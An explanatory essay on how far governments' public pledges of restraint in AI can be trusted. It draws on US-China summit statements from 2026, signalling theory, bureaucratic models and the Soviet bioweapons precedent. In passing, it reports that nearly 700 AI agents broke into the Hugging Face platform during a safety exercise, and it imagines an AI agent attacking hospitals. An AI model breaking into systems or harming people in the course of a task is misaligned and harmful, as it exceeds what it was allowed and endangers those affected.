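# How far a government's public statements of restraint in AI can be believed

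## What a statement of restraint promises and how it can prove false

A statement of restraint is a government's public claim that it does not, or will not, develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) in some specified way. Governments make such claims about nuclear command, about weapons that choose their own targets, and about keeping AI under human control in general. Other governments and outside analysts must decide how far to rely on these claims, usually without access to the laboratories and military units where a breach would happen. They must establish what a government has promised before they can judge whether the promise is honest, and the dealings between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 show that this can be difficult.

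### Two accounts of one summit

Xi Jinping ended a three-day visit to Washington on 25 September 2026. The White House published a fact sheet on the results late that night, and the Chinese government published its own account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which nearly match. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, a date for the next exchange, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents.

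The differences are small. Washington called the forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and promised the exchange "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" here is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, not the older term for a machine that outthinks every human. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The name itself matters little, but one government had announced an agreement that the other would neither confirm nor deny. Two months later, something similar happened over a more important matter.

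Neither text contains a promise of restraint. A government could honour both in full while training any model it liked and giving it to its army. American officials were fairly open about this. In a post that Stan quotes, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published a few hours before the fact sheet, says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and the fact sheet did little to change that. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks such limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows at present (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

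The incident channel is more substantial than the dialogue because it would require each side to do something at an awkward moment. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

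Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Governments may also hesitate to report a research accident because doing so reveals that the research exists. Until the two sides agree on a threshold, a government that keeps quiet about an incident breaks no commitment, but it also has no way to demonstrate good faith.

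The promised talks predate the summit. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a page from a Tsinghua University research centre. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry counted a session within the September trade talks, shortly before Xi's visit, as the first round. Vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the session. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gives 27 November as the date both sides confirmed for the second round.

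Before that second round, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release "and for keeping human judgment firmly in command", in remarks carried by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, called on 13 November for more dialogue and cooperation on AI and objected to treating such fields as security questions, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round only as planned for that month. By then the only dated promise in the September texts had yet to be met, but there was no sign that it had been broken.

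### From a promise to talk to a promise about use

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A listener could take these as two or three different pledges, because the first covers any military decision and the last covers only the launch of a major operation.

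The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", a line that mentions neither weapons nor operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets it beside Bessent's. The Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting also named no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed. The same article asks whether the American version would let a commander approve a whole operation or require him to confirm each strike. Neither government has answered in public, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

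On the day of the meeting, Trump also told the assembled leaders that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle SI", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. This need not contradict Bessent, because a state can accept a limit on how its army uses AI while rejecting every limit on building it. But the remark is a reason not to read the Shenzhen understanding as anything wider.

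Centrum.cz cites a precedent from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. Their statement is clearer than Bessent's because it covers much less, only a single kind of decision.

The other comparison is the declaration of the 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed the non-binding text, which covers human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Neither the United States nor China signed, although both had endorsed a vaguer call to action at the first REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023. Neither therefore has a 2026 REAIM pledge to keep or break, but not signing does not prove that either plans to do what the declaration advises against.

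A government can promise not to use AI for a certain purpose, to limit its development (for example, by not building models above a certain size or not researching a dangerous ability), to follow a procedure, or only to talk. The nuclear statement of 2024 concerns use, as does the Shenzhen understanding if Bessent reported it correctly. The REAIM declaration is mostly about procedure. In the September texts, the two sides promise talks and one procedure that they have yet to design. None of these commitments limits development, so they aren't evidence that Washington or Beijing has agreed to slow down.

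How much doubt a statement deserves also depends on its type. The promises that outsiders can most easily confirm tend to be the ones that constrain a government least. A meeting between two delegations on 27 November is easy to check, but little depends on it. Lives depend on whether an army lets software choose targets, which is very hard to check.

### How the same broken promise can have four causes

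Taking a statement at face value means treating it, without other evidence, as a sufficient guide to what the whole state does and will do. It can be such a guide only if the speaker is sincere, the agencies obey, the policy lasts, and the words mean what the audience thinks they mean.

A common worry is that a state will run a covert programme, one whose existence or purpose it conceals. A defence ministry that registers a data centre as a weather institute and trains hacking models there is running a covert programme. If the ministry announces that it is buying AI software to plan air raids but classifies the software's error rate, the programme is not covert, because only its details are secret. A covert programme breaks no promise if the state never made one, and a state can also break a promise openly.

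Suppose a government declares, "Our drones never fire on a person without an operator's approval." Two years later, engineers in a neighbouring country take apart a downed drone and find that it picked its last target and fired without anyone confirming the shot. Something has probably gone wrong with the declaration, but the engineers cannot tell from the wreck what it was.

The statement may be a deception, meaning that the leadership made it while approving the activity it denied. In this version, the defence minister had signed the order for self-firing software a month before he gave the speech. Proving this would take a document, such as a dated order, a budget line or the minutes of a meeting, showing that the people who spoke knew about the activity at the time. Outsiders seldom get such documents quickly. They come from leaks, defectors and intercepted messages, or from archives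 after the people involved have retired.

A statement of restraint can also prove false through internal non-compliance, in which the leadership means the statement but an agency, a laboratory or a state firm does not follow it. For example, a drone brigade might find a required approval step too slow under radio jamming, have a contractor remove it, and keep reporting to the capital that all is in order. In satellite images, this looks the same as deception by the government, but here the brigade is deceiving its own ministry as well as foreigners. Evidence of internal non-compliance includes orders forbidding the practice, inspectors whom the brigade misled, and officers whom the ministry punished before the story came out. Punishment after exposure is much weaker evidence, because a government that had lied would also want someone to blame.

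In a third version, the drones did need an operator's approval in the year of the speech, but the country then lost a border battle and the cabinet dropped the rule without telling anyone. This is reversal, where the statement was true when the government made it and the policy later changed. Dates matter most in this case, because drones built in the year of the speech should have the approval step and drones built after the battle should lack it. An observer has to date the statements as carefully as the drones, because if the minister repeats his old sentence after the cabinet's decision, the second speech is deception even though the first was true.

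Finally, a statement can be worded narrowly, so that it is literally true but covers less than its audience supposes. Suppose an officer approves a square on the map every morning, and the drone fires on anyone it finds inside until dusk. It is still true that an operator has approved. An observer can look for this failure before any drone comes down, by reading the military's definitions or by asking the government whether approval of an area counts. A refusal to answer is only a weak hint, because armies also have honest reasons to keep their rules of engagement secret. Real statements rely on terms like this. China's position on autonomous weapons depends on how it defines them, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy depends on what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Bessent's word "involved" is looser than either.

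The general point is that evidence separates two explanations only so far as it is more probable under one than under the other. The wreck is about equally probable under all four stories, so it counts against the declaration and does almost nothing to choose between them. (It is also a little probable if the government kept its word, since a radio fault or a planted drone could produce the same find, and an honest government would struggle to prove it.)

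A sensible inquiry would start with the wording, which is easy to study, then establish the dates, and only then try to learn who knew. The answer changes what a neighbour should do. Asking a liar for further assurances is pointless, but a government deceived by its own brigade might welcome inspectors. If the wording was at fault, a better-drafted sentence could fix it. If the government's sincerity is in doubt, outsiders will look for costly signals, meaning words or acts that would hurt a state planning to break its promise more than one planning to keep it.

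### Capability, conduct and intention

People arguing about whether a state is keeping its word often confuse its capability, conduct and intention. Capability is what the state could do with the chips, models, weapons and people it has. Conduct is what it is doing now. Intention is what its leaders plan to do.

Capability, conduct and intention are easy to confuse because a few inferences between them are valid. A state that has no drones able to choose targets is not using them, so proof of incapacity settles the question of conduct for the time being. A state that uses such drones must have them. Few other inferences hold. A drone that can fire on its own may never have done so, and a year without such shots could reflect either a firm policy or a lack of need. A government may sincerely intend restraint and have a brigade disobey. Intentions can also change quickly, whereas a chip industry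 takes years to build, so military planners tend to prepare for what a rival could do. But if capability alone counts as proof of bad intent, no country with a serious AI industry can ever make a believable promise.

The nuclear statement of 2024 is hard to check against conduct. It governs a decision that neither country has had to make since then, and may never have to make. An outsider could in principle examine how each side has arranged its command systems, but these are among the best-kept secrets either state has, so outsiders have only the declared intention to go on.

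With AI, the evidence on capability begins with compute, the processing capacity that developers need to train and run models. It requires large numbers of specialised chips and the electricity to power them. To train a model, engineers feed it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, which for the largest models takes many thousands of linked chips weeks or months. To run the finished model, they load those numbers onto chips and give it tasks. A single answer takes little compute, but serving millions of users takes a great deal. A small model can run on a processor inside a drone. Analysts often measure a stock of mixed chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing performance.

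Compute is physical and scarce, and governments try to control who gets it. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence; that same week, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad, as AsiaOne reported. Because chips can be rented abroad, a count of those inside a country's borders can understate what the country can do. Even a complete count would not show what the chips are for, since the same cluster can train a weather-forecasting model one month and a model that writes attack software the next.

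It also matters whether a promise covers training a model or using one. A pledge not to train models above a certain size restricts an activity that takes a lot of hardware, money and time. A pledge to keep a human in a military decision covers how soldiers run an existing model, and breaking it may take only a change to one software setting. The nuclear statement and the Shenzhen understanding are both pledges about use, so even a perfect inventory of American and Chinese chips would barely help an observer judge whether either is being kept.

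## What game theory and theories of government say a statement can reveal

A government will deny secretly building something it has renounced, whether or not it is doing so. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what a listener can learn from words in such a situation, and political scientists have studied what changes once the speaker has something to lose. Most of this work treats a state as a single person who knows his own mind, a convenient assumption that is doubtful for AI.

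### When free words still inform

Cheap talk is a message that costs the sender nothing to send and nothing to break. The standard model of it comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows a fact that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver, who knows what the sender wants and allows for it, then chooses an action that affects them both. Sobel and Crawford looked for equilibria, in which neither party could do better by changing strategy alone. They found that the sender splits the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the message can carry more information the closer the two parties' preferences are. (Four decades later, Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in one of the proofs and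 repaired it. The theorem stands.)

A small example shows why the intervals appear. The size of a military AI programme lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and the neighbour considers every size equally likely. The neighbour wants its defences to match the true size, while the government would like them to fall short by 0.1. Both sides dislike errors in either direction equally. The government cannot credibly announce an exact figure, because the neighbour would expect it to understate the size. But it can credibly say "limited" for anything below 0.7 and "large" for anything above. On hearing "limited", the neighbour prepares for the average of that range, 0.35, and on hearing "large" it prepares for 0.85. A government whose programme stands at exactly 0.7 wants the neighbour to prepare for 0.6, which is midway between the two responses, so it does not care which word it uses. Every other government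 prefers the honest word. If the conflict of interest shrinks from 0.1 to 0.04, four grades become possible. If it grows to 0.25, the neighbour can learn nothing from what the government says.

A vague statement can be a sign of partial honesty, since a listener might not believe a more precise one. Xinhua's line after the Shenzhen meeting, that AI should remain "under human control", is vague, although diplomats have other reasons for being vague.

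The example works only if the government does not want its neighbour wholly unprepared, perhaps because it also wants to deter an attack. A state hiding a forbidden programme usually does want its neighbour unprepared, so it wants the neighbour to believe in its restraint. An honest state wants to be believed too, so the neighbour cannot tell the two apart by a denial that either could make without consequence.

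Cheap talk is most informative where interests overlap. If one country's AI agent accidentally starts attacking hospitals in another, both governments want to avoid a war, so a quick message that nobody ordered the attack is useful. Consistency over time can also help a little. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but they think officials who stress the same aims for years give a rival some noisy evidence about their priorities.

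A small penalty for lying doesn't change much. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) added a second channel in which misreporting carries a penalty. As that penalty shrinks, his model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. The listener is much better off when the speaker can withhold facts but not falsify them, an approach that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. If a state could show its data-centre records and had no other reason to hide them, refusing would look suspicious. In practice, military secrecy is usually such a reason.

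Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability when evidence arrives, can put a size on all this. Suppose that an observer thinks it as likely as not that a state is restrained, meaning that it has no programme of the forbidden kind and plans none. Restrained states issue a statement of restraint with probability 0.9. Unrestrained states issue one with probability 0.7, since the denial is useful to them too. Once the state has made the statement, the probability that it is restrained is

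0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56.

The inputs are invented, but a six-point rise in the probability of restraint seems about right for a denial that nearly every government would make. Silence would be more informative. If one in ten restrained states stays silent, and three in ten unrestrained ones do, silence lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.25. This may explain why governments keep issuing statements that hardly anyone believes. By the same reasoning, a refusal to sign a declaration is stronger evidence when most states sign. Most of the countries at A Coruña left the REAIM declaration unsigned, so the missing American and Chinese signatures are weak evidence about either country.

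### What changes when lying is expensive

Now suppose that the state does something costly, which restrained states do with probability 0.6 and unrestrained ones with probability 0.1. The probability that the state is restrained then rises from 0.5 to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 0.86. Fewer restrained states take the costly action than make the statement, but the action is stronger evidence because restrained states are six times as likely as unrestrained ones to take it, while the ratio for the statement is only nine to seven. If the two are independent within each type of state, a state that does both reaches 0.89, so the statement adds little once the state has acted. Failing to act doesn't prove bad faith, since four in ten restrained states don't act either, and it lowers the probability only to 0.31.

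This calculation depends on the 0.1, and theorists have mostly tried to explain why a dishonest state would hold back. The political scientist Dan Reiter traces one explanation to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that states become more believable when they tie their own hands, making it impossible or ruinous to go back on their word. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) builds on this idea by formally comparing tying hands with sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by creating audience costs, the political damage he would suffer for publicly breaking his word. He sinks costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

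Fearon also noted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model does not seem to operate in every real case. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers a partial explanation. Mobilisation sinks costs, and it also ties hands by improving the chances of winning. When both effects are in one model, bluffing becomes possible again. A costly signal therefore shifts the odds but does not rule out a bluff, so the 0.1 should not be zero.

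These models mostly concern threats. If a rival defies a threat, everyone sees whether the state fights. But a state can secretly break a promise not to build something, and it then incurs an audience cost only if someone finds out. Tying hands therefore makes a promise of restraint believable only if a breach is likely enough to be detected. If exposure would harm a government four times as much as the secret programme would benefit it, for example, the risk deters the government only if the chance of being caught is above one in four.

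A promise's credibility also depends on who hears it. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on American television, while the Chinese public got a vaguer statement from Xinhua, so the American government has slightly more to lose by breaking it. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Experiments on audience costs have had mixed results.

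### Four kinds of cost and a promise not to build

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two categories of cost to Fearon's two. It classifies costs by whether they fall now or later, and by whether they depend on what the sender does afterwards. The two that Fearon left out are instalment costs, which the sender pays over time whatever happens, and reducible costs, which it pays at the start and can recover by keeping its word.

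*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four mechanisms to AI. Its examples appear below, with an assessment of how well each mechanism would support a promise not to build something.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | AI examples from CSET | Use for a promise not to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models | Good only if a breach would probably come to light |
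| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does next | Licensing and registration of algorithms, test facilities | Poor, unless the state gives up something that a builder would need |
| Instalment costs | Over time, whatever it does next | Sustained verification, accounting for chips in data centres | Good where the payments also produce evidence |
| Reducible costs | At once, with recovery if it keeps its word | More interpretable models, work on AI investment standards, alternative system designs | Good in principle, if the deposit is large enough |

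CSET defines costly signals as acts for which the sender loses something if it breaks a promise. This definition fits tying hands well but sunk costs poorly, because a state bears a sunk cost whether or not it keeps its word. Many of CSET's examples are also signs that a government is developing AI carefully. A government that pays for a large test facility shows that it wants its models to work reliably, but the facility would also help it finish a model it had promised not to make.

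A deeper problem with sunk costs is that an aggressive state would bear any cost that a peaceful state would. Patell and Guest ask how a state about to gain overwhelming power from AI could convince others that it would not use that power to threaten their survival. That is what they mean by restraint, so a state could show restraint and still build the most powerful AI in the world. Both a peaceful and an aggressive state would want to avoid a preventive attack while they were still vulnerable, but the aggressive one has more to gain from being left alone because it plans to dominate everyone afterwards. The same logic applies to a promise not to build. If two countries agree to stop, an honest one gains from the other stopping, while a cheat gains from that and from its own secret programme, so the cheat should value the agreement more.

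Sunk costs can still make a promise of restraint credible if a state that plans to cheat would lose more from the sacrifice than an honest one. A state that scraps the only plant able to make a certain component loses a great deal if it meant to use the plant, and little if it didn't. Good examples are hard to find in software. A state that deletes a trained model in front of cameras loses almost nothing if it has kept a copy elsewhere.

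Patell and Guest judge instalment costs inadequate by the same reasoning, because an aggressive state would keep bearing them while it waited. This seems too harsh on CSET's examples when the promise is not to build. A government that lets outsiders account for its chips every year spends money and gives up some secrecy, and if it is cheating, it risks exposure each time. The arrangement is valuable more for the evidence it produces than for its expense, and it strengthens the effect of tied hands by making a broken promise more likely to be detected. The government might later stop cooperating, as Quek notes of instalments generally, but outsiders would at least see that it had stopped.

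Quek illustrates reducible costs with civilian bomb shelters. They cost money when a government builds them and save lives if it carries out its threat to fight, so they make the threat more believable. A promise of restraint instead needs a deposit that the state recovers by behaving well. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids a weakness of ordinary deposits, which a state could wait to get back before it cheated.

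It would be hard to decide how large the deposit should be. A deposit that looks huge today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer, and a state with overwhelming power might take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, meaning that penalties set under today's balance of power may not bind after that balance changes. For more modest promises, such as not training one class of model for five years, the deposit may be manageable, but no government has tried anything like it.

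The strongest assurance is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an act that removes the option of breaking the promise. For example, a state might ensure that its AI systems lack a dangerous ability. A rival would need to believe that the systems it knows about lack the ability and that no other capable systems exist. A promise not to build such systems depends almost entirely on the second belief, and confirming that belief could require intrusive tracking of the country's compute.

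Companies make every row of the table harder to interpret. CSET notes that private firms lead much of AI innovation and may have interests that conflict with their governments', though CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that public and private messages can be powerful together. If a government promises restraint while its largest AI company advertises a product the promise rules out, foreign observers have to guess whether the government controls the company or the reverse.

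### Four agencies and one leader

Even a perfect signal from a leader shows only what the leader means to do. So read the 0.86 from the example as the probability that the leadership is sincere. Suppose that four agencies, perhaps a cyber command, an intelligence service, a weapons institute and a state-owned AI firm, could each run a serious programme. Under a sincere leadership, each complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that the whole state is restrained is then

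0.86 × 0.95⁴ = 0.70.

The other 0.30 consists of a 0.14 chance that the leadership is lying and a 0.16 chance that it is sincere but at least one agency disobeys. After a good costly signal, disobedience is therefore slightly more likely than deceit. More signals from the same leader soon stop helping, because even certainty that he is sincere would raise the total only to 0.81.

The independence assumption is surely wrong, and mostly in a direction that makes 0.70 too low. Agencies share a finance ministry, a security service that watches them and a view of how dangerous the outside world is, so they tend to comply or breach together. If all four always did the same thing, the chance that all complied would be 0.95, and the total would be 0.81. But compliance at one agency can also make a breach at another more likely, which would lower the total. For example, closing a project at a closely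 watched institute may push its staff and budget into a less watched one. With each agency's own rate fixed at 0.95, this effect cannot lower the total below 0.69, because at worst the four risks of 5 per cent never coincide and add up to 20 per cent.

If the agencies' failings have shared causes, an observer who catches one agency in a breach should trust the other three less than if the failings were unrelated.

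The number of agencies and their rate of compliance matter more than the correlation. The total falls to 0.51 with ten agencies at a compliance rate of 0.95, and to 0.35 with four at 0.80. The number of agencies may be small for a pledge not to train very large models, since few organisations have enough chips, but for a pledge to keep a human in every decision to strike, it includes each drone brigade that can change its own software.

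The 0.95 should also be the rate at which agencies obey a sincere leadership, as assumed here. An observer who uses an average that includes lying governments will underestimate how reliably agencies obey honest ones.

### Why agencies stray, and how useful that is to leaders

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) gives the best-known account of government as something other than a single decision-maker. It became a journal article in 1969 and a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. Allison compares foreign policy to a chess game in which an observer sees only the moves. The pieces might belong to several organisations, each moving its own by routine, or to several players with different aims who bargain over every move, even though the observer would naturally assume that one player is pursuing one plan.

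Most signalling theory assumes Allison's rational model, which treats a government as a single player. In his organisational model, a government's actions are largely the output of big organisations following standard procedures. If a minister announces that weapons will always need human approval, little changes until someone rewrites the purchasing rules, the training manual and the software specification. An observer should expect a lag, and should learn more from the manual than from another speech. In the bureaucratic model, policy results from bargaining among officials who hold different posts and want different things. A statement of restraint may therefore reflect a position that the foreign ministry pushed through and the defence ministry never accepted.

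Economists call a related difficulty the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a president, delegates work to an agent, such as a laboratory director, who knows more about it and wants something slightly different. The president cannot watch everything the director does. Deimen and Szalay (2017) modelled an expert who chooses what to learn before he gives advice or makes a decision. If the decision-maker delegates the decision, the expert finds out which action suits him best and takes it. If she only asks for advice, she discounts what she hears, and both lose something. But in some situations, an expert who can only advise gathers information that is equally useful to both of them, and then asking for advice works better than delegating.

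The model is about experts in general, but the same problem arises when a leader lets a laboratory decide whether its own AI system counts as forbidden. The leader will get the answer the laboratory prefers, and may repeat it abroad in good faith.

Secrecy makes the principal's position worse. The US Defense Department protects its most sensitive technology in special access programmes. If a programme is "waived", Patell and Guest explain, the Secretary of Defense can restrict briefings in Congress to the chair, the ranking member and two staff of the defence and intelligence committees. They suggest barring waived status for weapons derived from AI. This would reassure rivals a little by leaving fewer places to hide a programme, but announcing it might also alert them that such weapons were coming.

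In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) argued that the assumptions behind Allison's models were often hard to identify, that many of the hypotheses followed only loosely from them, and that several key claims about organisations were logically wrong. They also thought that Allison had misread parts of the literatures he drew on. When they sorted models by the number of actors and by the actors' goals, rationality and information, the organisational and bureaucratic models could both fall into the same category. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book left some of the conceptual problems unresolved and did not explain the crisis.

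Bendor and Hammond argued that Allison's rational model was too simple because it gave the single actor complete information, when uncertainty about others' motives is central to international politics. Adding that uncertainty produces the kind of model Fearon built, so bringing in agencies is no reason to abandon signalling theory. They also pointed out that officials who share the same goals can still fail to coordinate. An agency might break a pledge because nobody told it that the pledge covered its project. This would be internal non-compliance but not deliberate defiance, and a clear instruction would fix it.

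Stephen Krasner's objection in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) was more political. He argued that an American president chooses the agency heads and decides whose advice to hear, so the agencies' power depends largely on how much the president cares about an issue. When he pays attention to it, they mostly do what he wants. Krasner also thought the bureaucratic view endangered democracy because it relieved elected leaders of responsibility, and that leaders would find it attractive for the same reason.

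A divided government gives a leader a convenient excuse. A leader who orders a secret programme can place it in an agency known for its independence and feign shock when it comes to light. If foreigners believe him, his audience cost falls and the promise constrains him less. A state that claimed firm control when it made a pledge cannot be allowed to plead helplessness when the pledge fails. One partial remedy is for the pledge to name the bodies it covers and for the leader to accept responsibility for them in advance.

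Krasner's argument implies that disobedience is most likely on matters that don't interest the leader, so it would be less of a worry for nuclear launch than for the settings on a targeting program. That inference is limited, because a leader can care intensely about a technology without understanding what his engineers have built. Software can also act in ways that no official chose, and an outsider might mistake such an error for policy. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* suggests that automation could weaken states' ability to send and read signals.

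### Whether anyone can know a state's intentions

The calculations so far assume that an observer can learn something about a leader's intentions from evidence. Some scholars of international politics deny that he can learn enough to matter. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no state can ever be certain of another's intentions, because intentions are in people's heads and the people change. Prudent states, he argued, therefore seek as much power as they can. Sebastian Rosato took the case further in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), where he examined the evidence that optimists rely on, including a state's ideology, institutions, weapons and willingness to sign arms agreements. He concluded that none of it is reliable enough for great powers to be confident of one another's intentions, because a state with hostile plans could look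 much the same as one without them.

Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), started from the same uncertainty but argued that a state needs only enough confidence in its rival's trustworthiness to make cooperation a better bet than the alternative. A trustworthy state can build that confidence through gestures large enough that a state planning to exploit the other side would not make them, but small enough that an honest state would survive being exploited. Kydd thought that Soviet concessions had worked in this way at the end of the Cold War. Charles Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), argued that a state interested only in security can sometimes reveal this by choosing forces that are good for defence and poor for attack. He also stressed that arming against the worst case is itself risky because it may persuade a peaceful rival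 that it faces an aggressor.

The disagreement is partly about how much confidence is enough to justify cooperation. Suppose that cooperating with a restrained state brings a gain, and cooperating with a cheat brings a loss twice as large. Cooperation is then worthwhile if the probability of restraint is above two thirds, so the 0.70 from the example is just enough. If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold rises to 0.75, and 0.70 is too low. If the loss is national extinction, practically no evidence is enough. Mearsheimer and Rosato tend to have this last sort of case in mind, and they may well be right about it. But most promises about AI don't carry that risk. A state that keeps a somewhat better targeting model than it admitted to, for example, gains an advantage that its neighbour can probably survive.

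Certainty is also too strict a standard, because a state that cannot be certain its rival is peaceful cannot be certain the rival is hostile either, and it still has to choose a policy. Rosato's better argument is that a hostile state can imitate a peaceful one. This argument concerns the 0.1 in the worked example. It is nearly true of speeches, but much less true of letting foreigners count a state's chips, at least if they can see most of them.

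The optimists' premises are also hard to meet in AI. Glaser's signal works only if others can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and a model that finds flaws in software helps both defenders who want to repair them and attackers who want to use them. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, an old idea of Eric Drexler's called active shields, but class them as speculative. Kydd's reassurance requires gestures that hurt a dishonest state more than an honest one, and as the problem with sunk costs showed, these are harder to find for restraint than for threats. Both theories also concern what a government wants, so success for either would raise the 0.86 but would not affect the four agencies.

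The usual signalling models also assume that a state's character stays fixed. It may change, because a new leader may want different things, or the old one may come to want more as more becomes possible. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They still think that demonstrating restraint could be feasible in realistic conditions, in which rivals doubt that AI will bring overwhelming power or that the United States will get it. A rival might also need reassurance only until it catches up.

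A change in a state's intentions therefore matters more the faster the state could act on it. If building the forbidden system would take two years and a neighbour would probably notice within one, the state's current intentions are worth knowing, because the neighbour would still have a year to respond if they changed. A pledge about how a system is used gives the neighbour no such time, because a brigade could break it overnight.

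## Past pledges, covert programmes and agencies that disobeyed

The example of the four agencies used invented probabilities. Real figures would have to come from past cases in which governments renounced weapons. Some of those governments broke their word, and a few of the files are now open. These cases are poor evidence of how often governments lie, but much better evidence of who inside a government knows that a statement is false and how long outsiders take to find out.

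### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspection from the British draft, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Biological Weapons Convention of April 1972 therefore forbade states to develop, produce or keep biological weapons but provided no means of checking that they complied. The Soviet Union declared that it had no such weapons when it ratified the convention in 1975, according to slides on the programme's history from CISSM (2013), a security studies centre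 at the University of Maryland.

The Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so the violation was not a later change of policy. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and worried that Soviet biology was falling behind in genetic engineering. One of the largest treaty violations on record began partly as an attempt to fund that research. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure that the quotation is genuine. Genetic engineering also gave Yefim Smirnov, the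 general in charge of the existing programme, an argument for keeping it when some of his colleagues thought it useless.

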